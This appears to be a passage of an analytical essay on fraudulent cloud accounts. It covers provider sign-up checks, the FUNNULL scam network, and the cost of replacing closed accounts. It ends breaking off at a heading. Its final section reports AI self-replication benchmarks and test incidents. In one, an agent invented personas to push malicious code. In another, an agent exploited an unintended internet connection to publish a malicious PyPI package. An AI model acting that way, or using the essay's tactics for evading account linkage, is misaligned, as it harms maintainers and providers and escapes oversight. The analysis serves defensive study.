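Asking for extra proof gives both honest customers and fraudsters a second chance. Suppose the provider uses the stricter check but asks the people it stops for a document, and 80% of the honest ones provide it. It then loses 1,900 honest customers, the same as with the lenient check. But if more than about 8% of the 4,900 fraudsters it stopped can also produce a document, more than 500 bad accounts get through in total, and the provider would have done better with the lenient check. Given the price of forged licences, fraudsters could reach that share without much difficulty.

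A provider can also delay the strict check until a customer asks for a large quota. Small accounts can't lose it much money, and both Ho and Parks did their damage after persuading providers to give them more machines or more time to pay. If 2% of 95,000 honest customers ask for a large quota, a check that wrongly stops 10% of them will refuse 190 people, compared with 9,500 if it were applied to everyone at sign-up. Delaying the check does much less to stop a spammer or a spy, who may never need more than the one small server that came with the account.

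## Are budget server companies easier to deceive?

A spammer or spy who needs only one small server can rent it from many companies besides the three large clouds. These budget hosts range from Hetzner in Germany and OVHcloud in France, which run their own data centres, to businesses with a few employees that rent capacity from a larger company and resell it in smaller amounts. Some are probably easier to deceive than AWS, but several ask for more proof of identity than AWS's free plan does. A host that takes payment in advance has less reason to care who the customer is, so the customer may not need to deceive it.

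### What a five-dollar customer is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host with thin margins makes $1 a month in profit on a $5 server. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing an order, the review uses up five months of that profit, so the host can afford to review only a small share of orders. If a customer uses a stolen card, the bank reverses the $5 payment, and the host also pays a $15 fee, the host loses 20 months of profit on that server.

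Budget hosts also lose less by refusing an honest customer, because their margins are thin. If a typical customer stays for 20 months, the host gives up $20 by refusing one, whereas AWS might lose someone who would have spent thousands. In the earlier example of a stricter check, a provider with 5% fraudulent sign-ups refused 19 more honest customers for each extra fraudster it stopped. At that rate, this host would give up $380 to avoid a $20 loss. But if half its sign-ups were fraudulent, as some hosts reported to Spamhaus in 2012, it would refuse one more honest customer for each extra fraudster and break even. A budget host that attracts a lot of fraud can therefore have good reason to be stricter than a large cloud.

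Resale makes customers harder to trace because the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller, and has to rely on it to identify the person using a server and to act on complaints. Vultr offers a similar structure within its own service, which customers must ask support staff to turn on. Sub-accounts run servers independently, and a parent account pays for them all.

### What prepayment protects

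Some budget hosts require customers to pay in advance, so they can't end up with an unpaid bill. KernelHost runs every server on prepaid credit and accepts more than 30 cryptocurrencies, according to its *Payment and billing*. Such a host may still lose the money to a chargeback if the customer paid with a stolen card, but no cardholder can reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

Prepayment in cryptocurrency removes the warning that ended the frauds of Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks, who both lost accounts over unpaid bills. A customer who prepays this way under a false name will never miss a payment or cause a chargeback, so the host will probably learn of a problem only from its own monitoring or from the people the customer's server attacks. Police may be able to trace the coins to an exchange that knows who bought them, but the host sees only that the money arrived. Because customers must spend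 their own money, prepayment works well against miners but poorly against people who mainly want to hide.

The larger budget hosts mostly don't work this way. Hetzner's *Payment Overview* (2025, last changed July 2026) says that the company bills in the month after use and doesn't accept cryptocurrency. Hetzner reacts faster when a new customer pays late, and may lock the servers early if the first invoice goes unpaid. DigitalOcean also bills for servers after use, but it accepts stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, from some customers. It charges these customers $25 at the start as credit. A customer on the lowest tier can owe the same amount before DigitalOcean tries to collect, so the deposit covers most of the risk that the wallet will be empty later.

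### Scores, documents and shared records

Budget hosts usually use software to select which orders employees review. At Hostens, a small host, software checks every order and staff review the suspicious ones, according to Ieva in *Why my order is marked as fraud?* If the risk score is too high, Hostens rejects the order, but the customer can still send a scan of an identity document. A host can calculate the score itself or buy it from a company that screens orders for many merchants. A purchased score can be better because the screening company may have seen the same card or device elsewhere.

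Hosts can also buy identity checks, so they don't need a large fraud department to compare a face with a passport. The Paypers' *Hetzner teams up with iDenfy to optimise identity verification at onboarding* reports that Hetzner replaced a manual process with automated checks from iDenfy, a Lithuanian company. netcup's *Identity verification* describes a check that photographs the customer's document and then takes three pictures of his face. Contabo's *Why do I need to verify my purchase?* describes a much less demanding check, in which a customer whose order needs verification emails his contact details and proof of address, which can be a scanned utility bill. The scan doesn't prove that he is the person named on the bill.

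According to Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024), customers can verify an account with either a copy of an identity document or a prepayment from their own credit card. The document is evidence of who the customer is. The prepayment shows that the card works and gives Hetzner some money to set against the bill, but, like the one-dollar holds at the large clouds, it can't show that the customer owns the card.

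Hosts can also share records of bad customers through FraudRecord, a database where hosting companies report customers and check new applicants against other hosts' reports. This helps against someone who uses the same name and email address at each host, but it would have done less against Parks, who came back with new ones. The reports can also harm honest people, because a report about a stolen identity may count against its real owner, and a host may report a customer after an ordinary billing dispute.

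A cruder method is to refuse customers from whole countries. The small host Server.net, in its *Customer Verification & KYC Policy*, turns away citizens and residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. The rule shuts out honest Ukrainians and does little against a fraudster with a false identity from another country.

### Limits that don't depend on identity

A host can also restrict new accounts, which works even if it accepts a false name. LetsCloud's *Limit rules for new customers* allows one server at first, and the company disables trial servers after 24 hours and deletes them after 48.

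DigitalOcean publishes unusually detailed limits for each customer tier. According to its *Resource Limits for Teams and Products*, a customer on the lowest tier can run three servers, each on a plan costing up to $48 and none with graphics processors. If the prices are monthly, three $48 servers would reach the $25 billing threshold in about five days.

Customers can raise their "trust tier" immediately with a one-time prepayment, according to DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams*. For $50, a customer gets ten servers, one of which can have graphics processors. For $4,000, a customer gets 100 servers and 16 graphics machines, if DigitalOcean has them available. Ho and Parks had to tell convincing stories to get large quotas, but a DigitalOcean customer can get one by prepaying.

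Prepayment protects DigitalOcean against miners. The company's *Prepayment and Resource Tier Terms* makes prepayments non-refundable. A miner who prepaid $4,000 of his own money could in principle use that credit and then run up another $4,000 before a charge failed. At Parks's ratio of $3.60 of computing per dollar mined, that $8,000 of computing would earn him about $2,200, so he would lose around $1,800. The protection is much weaker if he prepays with a stolen card.

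OVHcloud's *How to increase Public Cloud quotas* says the company limits quotas "for security reasons" and considers an account's age and paid invoices before raising them. The company also sells credit that comes with a quota of up to 200 servers. New customers get £175 of free credit for a month, but may have few ways to raise their quota until they pay an invoice.

Most of the hosts also block outgoing mail. Mail servers pass messages to one another through a numbered channel called port 25, and programs use two others, 465 and 587, to hand mail to a delivery service. Vultr's *Why is SMTP blocked* says the company blocks port 25 on new servers and decides case by case whether to open it. Customers can still send through an outside mail company, which then has to deal with any spammers among them. DigitalOcean's *Why is SMTP blocked?* says the company blocks all three ports on every server.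 Hetzner wants to build trust before it opens the ports, according to its statement quoted in the forum thread *Ports blocked (Hetzner cloud server)*. Customers can ask only after they have been there for a month and paid an invoice.

Blocking outgoing mail makes a server nearly useless for sending spam directly, even if the spammer signed up with a perfect forged passport, but it doesn't stop anyone from hosting a scam site or controlling infected computers.

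### Five hosts compared

The table draws on the companies' own documentation, except for Hetzner's mail rule, which comes from the forum thread. The document and mail rules listed for OVHcloud are those of its American branch.

| | Cryptocurrency | Checks at sign-up or order | Limits on new accounts | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzner | No | Identity document or card prepayment, if asked | Staff review requests for more; large first orders may be refused | Ports 25 and 465 blocked for at least a month |
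| OVHcloud | Not listed | Photo ID, picture of the card and selfie with the ID, if asked | Quota depends on age, paid invoices or purchased credit | Port 25 blocked |
| DigitalOcean | Stablecoins, from some customers | Payment method; possible hold on a card | Three small servers, no graphics processors | All three ports blocked |
| Vultr | Yes, through BitPay | Hold on a card, or a small deposit by other methods | Cap on the number and cost of servers | Port 25 blocked |
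| Linode (Akamai) | Not at sign-up | Phone code and payment method; sometimes photo ID and picture of the card | Default limit on the number of servers | All three ports blocked for some new accounts |

Akamai's *Get started* says that Linode activates most accounts instantly and reviews a small number by hand. Linode's *I tried signing up and now I’m being asked to verify* lists common triggers for a document request: a proxy that hides the customer's location, contact details that are hard to verify, or a sign-up far from the stated address. Hetzner asks applicants not to use a free email address or a VPN. Most new AWS customers, by contrast, can now start without a card.

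The documentation can't show how well these sign-up checks work. OVHcloud has the most demanding list of documents, but a host that asks one customer in a thousand for a selfie may let in more fraud than one that asks everybody for a phone code.

### Refusals without a reason

Honest customers complain that these checks reject them without saying why. In *How do I set up an account when automated systems keep canceling*, a developer in Japan whose team had used AWS for six or seven years says Linode cancelled his new account for "activity or patterns associated with fraudulent behavior". He guessed that his address didn't match his card, corrected it and tried again. Linode cancelled his second and third accounts too.

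In *Why system reject me?*, Linode tells another refused customer that it can't give specifics because it has to protect its methods. Staff will look at the sign-up again if he writes in, but if he hears nothing, the refusal stands. In *Account locked what is wrong with my registration*, a DigitalOcean customer who found his account locked just after paying got a somewhat more helpful answer. The reply attributed the lock to automated checks and "a large amount of attempted fraud", and pointed him to a support ticket he could use to verify himself.

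Withholding the reason for a rejection hurts honest customers more than fraudsters, though hosts are right that a fraudster who learns which detail gave him away can change it. A fraudster with many identities can find out what works by trial and error. The developer in Japan had only one identity and had to guess, and his repeated attempts probably also made him look more like a fraudster. Hosts can reduce the problem by publishing common triggers, as Linode and Hetzner do, without telling individual applicants which ones applied to them.

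Identity checks can delay existing customers too. In *Order (#177027041) in 'Awaiting Documents' status for 11 days*, a man who had rented from OVHcloud's SoYouStart brand for years ordered five extra internet addresses for a new server. OVHcloud asked for identity documents. He sent his passport and a bank statement a few hours later, but was still waiting on the eleventh day. OVHcloud's American branch gives customers about 48 hours to send their documents before it cancels the order.

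These complaints don't show how often hosts refuse honest people, and some of the complainers may be fraudsters. One refused Linode customer argued in *Why did they Report it* that PayPal would never have let him keep an account if he were dishonest. That proves little, because the fraudsters Spamhaus described in 2012 often paid through other people's PayPal accounts.

### Does abuse move to the weakest host?

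The cases described earlier give limited support to the common claim that a stricter host only pushes criminals to a laxer one. Parks went back to the same provider within a day of losing an account. PurpleUrchin used GitHub, Heroku and Togglebox at the same time, so it was spreading its accounts across providers as well as replacing them. Its GitHub sign-ups rose when Heroku closed its free plans, which may be displacement, but GitHub wasn't obviously the weakest target left.

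Docker was already closing thousands of accounts in April 2021, before GitLab's card rule took effect, so the miners who overwhelmed Docker that year don't appear to have been displaced from GitLab. High coin prices probably drove miners to both companies.

Mail blocking could provide a better test. RamNode's *Outgoing/SMTP Policy* says that the company began blocking outgoing mail on port 25 in some regions in December 2023 and would extend the block to all regions by 1 December 2026. The company cites continuing abuse, which harms its other customers by damaging the reputation of its internet addresses. If spammers moved to RamNode's open regions after the first blocks, complaints there should have risen. RamNode could check this in its own records, but would miss spammers who left for another company.

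Criminals also have reasons to avoid the host that is easiest to deceive. Other networks may block its addresses if they have a bad reputation. A group like Peach Sandstorm, which ran its servers on Azure, may accept stricter checks to get addresses with a better reputation.

Spamhaus counted 1,017 command-and-control servers at DigitalOcean and 335 at Amazon, but these counts don't settle the question either. They aren't adjusted for size, and Amazon is much larger, so the gap per server must be wider than three to one. If Amazon had ten times as many servers as DigitalOcean, DigitalOcean's rate would be about 30 times Amazon's.

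Even a rate adjusted for size wouldn't show that DigitalOcean is easier to deceive, because many of its customers run a small server without professional help, and criminals may break into those servers more often. If 80% of the 1,017 servers were hacked customer machines, criminals would have rented only about 200, compared with about 800 if 20% were hacked. Some of the rented servers might be on accounts with false names but genuine payments, which a card-based fraud check would miss.

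DigitalOcean could use records that Spamhaus can't see to estimate how many of these servers criminals set up themselves and how many they hacked. A server that starts controlling infected computers an hour after a new customer creates it is probably the criminal's own, while one that ran a bakery's website for three years beforehand was probably hacked. The owner of a hacked server is also more likely to reply when the host writes.

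## How long do fraudulent accounts last, and how many would a fleet need?

A server that attacks other computers on its first day may be shut down that same day, while one that just hosts a web page may run until its trial credit expires. To keep a fleet of disposable servers running, an operator has to open new accounts as fast as providers close the old ones. The number of accounts needed depends on how many servers each account can run and how long the account lasts.

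### What limits an account once it is open

Google Cloud's trial terms let a customer use eight processor cores at once, enough for four two-core machines. According to a reply to jmoreno844, a trial user on Google's forum, some new accounts also have a quota on total cores across all regions, so spreading machines over several data centres doesn't always help. Google Cloud says quotas may rise as a customer uses the service more, and that customers can ask for an increase unless they're on a free trial.

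Trial credit also caps spending. At an invented price of five cents an hour for a core and its memory, eight cores running day and night would cost $9.60 a day and use up Google's $300 credit in about a month, long before the 90-day limit. Google Cloud then stops the servers, but the customer has 30 days to upgrade to a paid account and perhaps recover them before Google permanently deletes them.

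Providers also watch what the servers do. Google bans mining during the trial, and mining is fairly easy to notice because it keeps the processors fully busy for days. Heavy use isn't proof of mining, since an honest customer may be rendering a film. A server that controls infected computers is harder to spot because it uses little processing power and its traffic can look like that of a small website. The provider may learn about it only from an outside complaint. This takes time because the victim has to notice the attack and find out whose server it came from, and the provider's staff then have to check the complaint, or anyone could take down a rival's website with a false one.

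Payment problems can end an account even if nobody has complained about it. An expired or invalid payment method is a common reason for Google to suspend billing. If the owner of a stolen card has the bank cancel it, a server billed to that card may be shut down. Nonpayment takes longer to stop a small server, because its charges can take weeks to reach even a low billing threshold.

The provider can also close an account because it is linked to another one. The two may share a card, a phone number or a device, or their servers may do the same unusual thing. This threatens a fleet much more than a single server, because one mistake can expose all the fleet's accounts.

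### Why graphics processors are harder to get

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Google doesn't let trial customers add GPUs to their machines. Upgrading removes that ban, but the customer still needs a quota. The H100 is a GPU that companies use for large AI models. Under Google Cloud's instructions for machines that it can take back at short notice, a customer who wants H100s needs one quota for H100s in the chosen region and another for GPUs of all types in all regions.

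Paying customers may have a GPU quota of zero. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a developer working on Korean speech software asked Google for a single small GPU, which he expected to cost $35 to $140 a month. His billing was active, but he saw an instruction in the control panel to enter a new quota "between 0 and 0", and Google's system automatically rejected his request. A trial user got the same message in *I can't deploy any model from Model Garden (Free Trial)*, with his usage history given as the reason.

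A long history doesn't always help either. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a customer called miend complained that his requests were automatically refused even though he had paid Google for a long time. The sales team said it couldn't help because his project was personal and not part of an organisation. These individual complaints don't show how often Google refuses, but they suggest that an aged account may be worth little to a buyer who wants GPUs. They also suggest why a fraudster might claim to run a company, as Charles Parks did.

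Azure's free account also doesn't allow quota increases, so a GPU quota that starts at zero stays there until the customer upgrades. AWS's free plan excludes its reserved AI machines, and any new AWS account may start with a reduced quota. Even without these limits, if a machine with eight large GPUs costs $30 an hour, again an invented price, AWS's initial $100 credit would last a little over three hours and Azure's $200 less than seven.

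GPUs are easier to get at DigitalOcean, where a $50 prepayment raises a customer's limits to include one GPU machine. Someone who needs GPUs in bulk still has to persuade a provider that he will pay for them, or take over the account of a customer who already has them. Almost any account, by contrast, can run an ordinary small server.

### FUNNULL and its 1,400 rented addresses

The best evidence on how long criminals keep servers at large clouds comes from FUNNULL, the company that hosted investment scams. It ran a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that is normally used to make websites faster by sending pages to visitors from a nearby server. FUNNULL's customers included fake trading platforms, imitation gambling sites and copies of luxury shops that stole passwords.

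FUNNULL's design kept its customers' websites running when it lost servers. When someone types a website's name, their computer looks up the numerical address of the server that hosts it. A name can also point to another name, which points to an address. FUNNULL's customers pointed their names at one of FUNNULL's own, and FUNNULL pointed that name at whatever servers it had. If a cloud company closed a server, FUNNULL only had to change its own entry to move every website using that entry to another server. CyberScoop reports that the FBI saw hundreds of FUNNULL's domains move to new addresses at the same time.

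One fake trading platform used the name and logo of CME Group, an American exchange company, for about two years. It went offline only after the security company Silent Push wrote about the network in October 2024. Most of the cloud servers that FUNNULL rented lasted for a much shorter time.

The entries that connected the websites to the servers were public, so Silent Push could look up FUNNULL's names and list the addresses behind them. Its January 2025 report, *Infrastructure Laundering*, counts over 1,200 addresses that FUNNULL had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had taken down nearly all of them by then, most within a few weeks and some within days, but FUNNULL kept getting new ones. In December 2024, nearly 40% of its addresses belonged to Amazon or Microsoft, and many of the others belonged to hosting companies in Asia.

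Silent Push calls this "infrastructure laundering": criminals rent servers from reputable clouds through intermediaries to make their websites look more legitimate. It contrasts this with bulletproof hosting, in which the host itself ignores complaints. Amazon and Microsoft did close FUNNULL's servers, as FUNNULL expected.

Amazon objected to the term, saying that nothing illicit had become legitimate and that a cloud address is no harder to block than any other. That is true of a single address, but a company protecting its employees can block a disreputable host's whole network and lose little, while blocking Amazon's whole network would cut them off from thousands of ordinary websites.

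### How FUNNULL got the servers

Amazon said that FUNNULL "uses fraudulent methods to temporarily acquire infrastructure, for which it never actually pays". This is strong evidence of fraud because Amazon can see the accounts and the unpaid bills, although it also had an interest in rejecting the suggestion that it profited from scams. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, reports that Amazon wouldn't tell Silent Push whether FUNNULL had used hijacked accounts, stolen cards or something else.

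Silent Push saw signs of stolen or fraudulent accounts, but warned that outsiders can see little of how FUNNULL acquired the addresses. It thinks FUNNULL used "account mules", people who open or obtain accounts on someone else's behalf. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the company, said Amazon had confirmed this, but Amazon's published statement doesn't mention mules. Microsoft said only that it enforces its policies and welcomes reports of abuse. Edwards thought it "very likely" that the same thing was happening at Microsoft.

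The U.S. Treasury Department describes the arrangement differently in *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, where it says that FUNNULL bought addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals. FUNNULL may have paid some providers and cheated others, or the department may have used "purchasing" loosely. The case is good evidence that criminals can keep replacing servers at large clouds for years, but much weaker evidence about any one way of opening the accounts.

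Silent Push asked why Amazon and Microsoft hadn't noticed that so many servers belonged to the same network. If each mule used their own card and phone number, the sign-up details wouldn't have connected the accounts. But FUNNULL's public DNS records pointed to all the servers, so a provider that knew FUNNULL's domain names could have checked them each day and shut down the servers at any new addresses. Providers told Silent Push that the complicated chain of domain names had kept them from detecting the network in real time.

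Amazon complained in turn that Silent Push never reported the addresses through Amazon's abuse channels, and that Amazon had learned of the research from a journalist. It said it was already suspending the accounts by then and suspended more after reading a draft. Outside researchers evidently knew about some accounts that Amazon had missed, so reporting them directly would probably have gotten them suspended sooner.

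### The sanctions and what followed

On 29 May 2025 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on FUNNULL and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, making it generally illegal for Americans to do business with them. The department linked FUNNULL to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. American victims had reported losses of over $200 million, averaging more than $150,000 each, so the total comes from roughly 1,300 people, and many others probably never reported their losses.

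On the day of the sanctions, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported, citing Edwards, that Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from FUNNULL's network but Amazon's had not. One Amazon server seemed to have been there since 2023. Amazon said it had "stopped hundreds of attempts this year". Even 200 by then would average more than one a day. Amazon didn't say how many attempts had succeeded.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that Liu still had accounts in his own name at Facebook, PayPal and GitHub five weeks after he was sanctioned. LinkedIn removed his profile only after KrebsOnSecurity asked about it. GitHub said its policy is to lock the accounts of sanctioned people without removing them. Banks routinely check their customers against the sanctions list, but Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, said technology companies are often less careful, particularly with free accounts. These companies would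 have found an account in a mule's name much harder to recognise as Liu's.

Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (April 2026) reports that the criminal network behind FUNNULL had adapted by going from nine main routing names to more than 175 random ones. Many of its websites now refused visitors from the United States, which made them harder for American investigators to see. The network also did business through front companies under other names. One claimed to have served customers since 2015, though its owner had registered its domain in March 2025.

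FUNNULL also still used large clouds. Silent Push had stopped seeing Microsoft addresses by May 2025, but they were behind one routing name from June to November. Amazon appeared to be catching up with the network, and Silent Push saw some routing names lose their Amazon addresses. The sanctions and extra attention seem to have forced FUNNULL to change how it worked, but they didn't cut off its supply of servers.

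### What the measured lifetimes show

No provider seems to have published how long fraudulent cloud accounts last. The table collects the nearest measurements, including some from cases described earlier.

| What lasted | How long | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| FUNNULL's Amazon and Microsoft addresses, to January 2025 | Most a few weeks at most, some only days | One account may hold several addresses |
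| Addresses behind one FUNNULL routing name, 2025 | About a month | They came from nearly 40 networks, not just large clouds |
| Two unusually durable FUNNULL addresses at Amazon, 2025 | Five and seven months | Silent Push picked them out as exceptions |
| Ho Jun Jia's AWS account as Marc Merrill | 85 days | AWS thought he was a large existing customer |
| PurpleUrchin's GitHub projects | A day or two | The group may have deleted them itself |
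| Phone-verified Google accounts, 2014 study | Google disabled 68% within a month | These weren't cloud accounts |

FUNNULL's figures could be wrong in either direction. FUNNULL may have dropped an address because other companies had blocked it, while the account behind it stayed open. It may also have left an entry pointing to a server that Amazon had already closed, which would make the server seem to last longer than it did.

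Silent Push's own figures suggest that addresses lasted longer on average than "a few weeks". FUNNULL had 438 addresses in one December 2024 count, and nearly 40% of them, or about 170, would have been at Amazon and Microsoft. If it always kept that many, 1,400 addresses would make about eight full sets. At three weeks per set, they would last less than six months. But Silent Push had been following FUNNULL's use of Amazon for nearly two years, and to cover two years, each address would have to last about three months on average.

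FUNNULL may have had far fewer cloud servers for most of that time, or Silent Push may have missed many short-lived ones. It's also possible that most addresses disappeared quickly while a few lasted very long. If nine accounts last 10 days each and a tenth account lasts 200, the average lifetime is 29 days. This average determines how many replacements a fleet needs.

### Calculating the replacements

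Suppose someone wants to keep *S* servers running and can run *q* servers on each account. He then needs *S*/*q* working accounts. If an account lasts *L* days on average, he has to replace *S*/(*qL*) of them a day. Some sign-ups fail, so if only a share *p* of attempts succeed, the number he needs is

attempts per day = *S* / (*q* × *L* × *p*)

A hypothetical fleet of 100 servers, with five on each account, needs 20 accounts. If accounts last 10 days on average, the owner loses two a day. If 25% of sign-up attempts succeed, he needs eight attempts a day to replace them. At $5 per attempt for cards, phone codes and other expenses, he spends $40 a day, or 40 cents per server per day.

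Now suppose the provider improves both detection and screening, so that accounts last one day and only 5% of attempts succeed. He loses all 20 accounts every day and needs 400 attempts to replace them. That costs $2,000 a day, or $20 per server. The shorter life multiplies the cost by ten, and the lower success rate multiplies it by another five.

For small servers, even the easier case is more expensive than renting legitimately, since a $5-a-month VPS costs about 17 cents a day. Buying accounts doesn't much change this. A $30 AWS account that runs five servers for 10 days costs 60 cents per server per day.

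The cost matters far less to an investment scammer than to a miner. In the easier case, the $150,000 that FUNNULL's average American victim lost would pay for 100 servers for about ten years. In the harder case, the fleet would cost $730,000 a year, or about what five such victims lost. A miner can't spend $20 a day on a small server that earns him a few cents.

The number of attempts may not be a serious obstacle either. At its peak rate, PurpleUrchin could have made 400 attempts in a couple of hours. But it reached that rate mainly against free services with weak checks, and the same software might have failed almost every time at a provider with stricter checks.

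Undetected accounts rarely need replacing. If the fraudster's five servers per account ran for the full 90 days of a Google trial and his success rate stayed at 25%, he would need less than one attempt a day to maintain the fleet. A trial's time limit therefore does little to stop a patient person with small, inconspicuous servers, so the provider has to find the accounts before they expire.

### When all the accounts close together

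The formula gives a long-run average, which is misleading if the provider closes linked accounts together. If each of the 20 accounts has a 10% chance of closing on any day, independently of the others, the owner usually loses one, two or three a day and has practically no chance of losing all 20 at once.

If the accounts all share a card, or their servers all report to the same machine, the provider may find every account once it finds one. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening each day. The average life of an account is still 10 days, and the formula still gives eight attempts a day, but the owner now loses the whole fleet at once. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 days is about 96%.

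After such a loss he needs 20 new accounts, or 80 attempts at the old success rate. At his usual eight attempts a day, rebuilding would take ten days, and he might lose everything again before he finished. If he never builds beyond 100 servers, he will have only about 60 on average. He could rebuild faster by making all 80 attempts in one day, but a sudden burst of similar applications is easier to notice. The provider has also just learned what his accounts look like, so his success rate may fall while he is rebuilding.

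Mass closures do happen, as sellers of Twitter accounts found in 2013. In October 2026 Microsoft blocked more than 20,000 accounts in one operation against phishing services, according to *Microsoft і Японія викрили мережу кіберзлочинців* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Microsoft also got an American court order to seize the services' domains (Greig, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*, 2026). These were user accounts, not rented servers, but a cloud company could close linked server accounts in the same way.

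Operators can protect a fleet by spreading its servers over several providers and keeping their details separate. FUNNULL had more than half of its addresses outside Amazon and Microsoft, so losing every server at both would have been a serious setback but wouldn't have shut it down. Silent Push found that the network also divided its servers into groups so that an investigator who discovered one group wouldn't see the others. This separation costs money because each group needs its own cards, phone numbers and addresses.

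Linking accounts by shared details can also hurt honest customers. Students may share a university's network, and a web designer may open accounts for a dozen clients with one card. A provider that closes every account sharing a detail with a fraudulent one will sometimes shut out an innocent business. Several shared details, or servers that clearly work together, are much better grounds for closing accounts than a single shared network.

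### Which control hurts most

In the formula, halving any one of the number of servers per account, the average account life or the success rate doubles the attempts that a fleet needs. In practice, the controls on these quantities differ in how far a provider can tighten them and in how many honest customers they hurt.

A quota of zero is the most effective. If a fraudster's accounts aren't allowed any GPUs (*q* = 0), they can't get a single GPU server, however many accounts they have. The provider can be this strict because most new customers don't need GPUs, although the rule shuts out people like the developer with the Korean speech project. It can't set the quota for ordinary servers to zero without turning away new customers altogether.

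For ordinary servers, closing accounts sooner is probably better than refusing more people at sign-up. A provider that acts on what the servers do has better evidence, so it should stop fewer honest customers. Short account lives also raise the number of accounts needed by more than the formula predicts, because each new server takes time to set up. If setup takes half a day, an account that lasts 10 days loses 5% of its life and one that lasts a day loses half. The harder case would then need about 800 attempts a day instead of 400.

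The provider gains most by finding the accounts that last longest. In the earlier example of ten accounts, nine last 10 days and one lasts 200. Closing the nine twice as fast lowers the average life only from 29 days to about 25. Closing the tenth after 10 days lowers it to 10, so the fleet needs almost three times as many attempts. Amazon may have closed most of FUNNULL's servers within weeks, but the one that apparently lasted from 2023 to May 2025 could have done as much work as dozens of the others.

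Closing accounts faster does little against someone who needs servers only briefly. Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic to knock them offline, is good at moving through new cloud accounts. Even if such a group has a server for only an hour, he said, "they've already done their damage". At five servers per account, a group that wants 100 servers for an hour needs 20 accounts, whether accounts last one day or ten. The provider therefore has to stop the group at sign-up, limit how many servers each account can start, or recognise that the accounts are connected before the attack begins.

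## Could an AI agent keep up the account churn?

An AI agent running a fleet of disposable servers would lose accounts for the same reasons as a human fraudster and need to replace them just as quickly. It would have to fill in sign-up forms, receive verification codes, pay, pass the occasional identity check, move its work when an account closed, and keep the provider from linking each new account to the old ones.

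Ordinary software can do some of this. In 2022, PurpleUrchin's program opened three to five accounts a minute. But such a program may stop working when a provider redesigns its sign-up form, and it can't answer an unexpected question from a billing team. An AI agent can read a page it has never seen and work out what to type. It can also write emails like the ones Charles Parks used to stall his providers. So an agent is likely to help a fraudster most with the work that still takes a person's time.

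### The RepliBench tests

The most useful measurements come from *RepliBench*, a benchmark published in April 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one family, the model has to open an AWS account, which includes receiving codes by email and text message. In another, it has to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie that will fool a simple KYC check. AISI simulated the cloud providers and payment companies where it could, so the models didn't face real fraud teams.

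AISI tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine families. The models were good at navigating providers' websites and choosing the right size of machine, but they failed the identity check completely.

Allowing ten tries is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. This matters less for sign-ups, since a fraudster can usually try again. The fleet of 100 servers in the earlier example lost two accounts a day and needed eight attempts to replace them. At a 7% success rate, it would need about 29 attempts, which at $5 each would cost about $140 a day instead of $40. Failing to move the work in time is worse, because an agent that loses its last server has no server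 from which to try again.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, updates these results with newer scores on 11 of the 20 tests. Success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model has to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. If obtaining the weights, renting a machine, copying the model and keeping access each worked 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would work about 13% of the time.

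Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 scores are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can do now. The scores also don't account for any ways in which a simulation is easier than the real world. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to.

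### Forms, puzzles and phone codes

Agents have since opened accounts on real websites without permission, during tests that went wrong. In July 2026 AISI gave several models internet access and a cybersecurity challenge, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The agent invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

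The agent got past GitHub's defences against automated sign-ups, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. PurpleUrchin had solved GitHub's sign-up puzzles in 2022 with simple image analysis, and Storm-1152 sold a puzzle-solving service, so an agent that couldn't solve a puzzle could pay someone else to do it. Puzzles probably wouldn't hold up an agent for long, although a few successful sign-ups don't show how often one would fail. Unlike most cloud companies, GitHub also doesn't require a payment card for a free account.

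Another agent had much more trouble with phone verification. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to find secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site for downloading Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email provider required a phone number. The model looked for a free number and didn't find one, then tried to pay for one and failed. Eventually it got an email address from a provider that didn't require a phone number, and used it to open the PyPI account.

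In RepliBench the agent only had to deal with a simulated text message. On the real internet, a phone check held up a very capable model because the model had no money to buy a phone number. An American verification code costs 26 cents on average, so the check is a real barrier to an agent that starts with nothing, but not once it has a few dollars or a human helper. The episode also shows a weakness in any sign-up that accepts credentials from other companies. The email provider's phone check worked as intended, but PyPI accepted an address from a different provider that had no such check.

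### Paying

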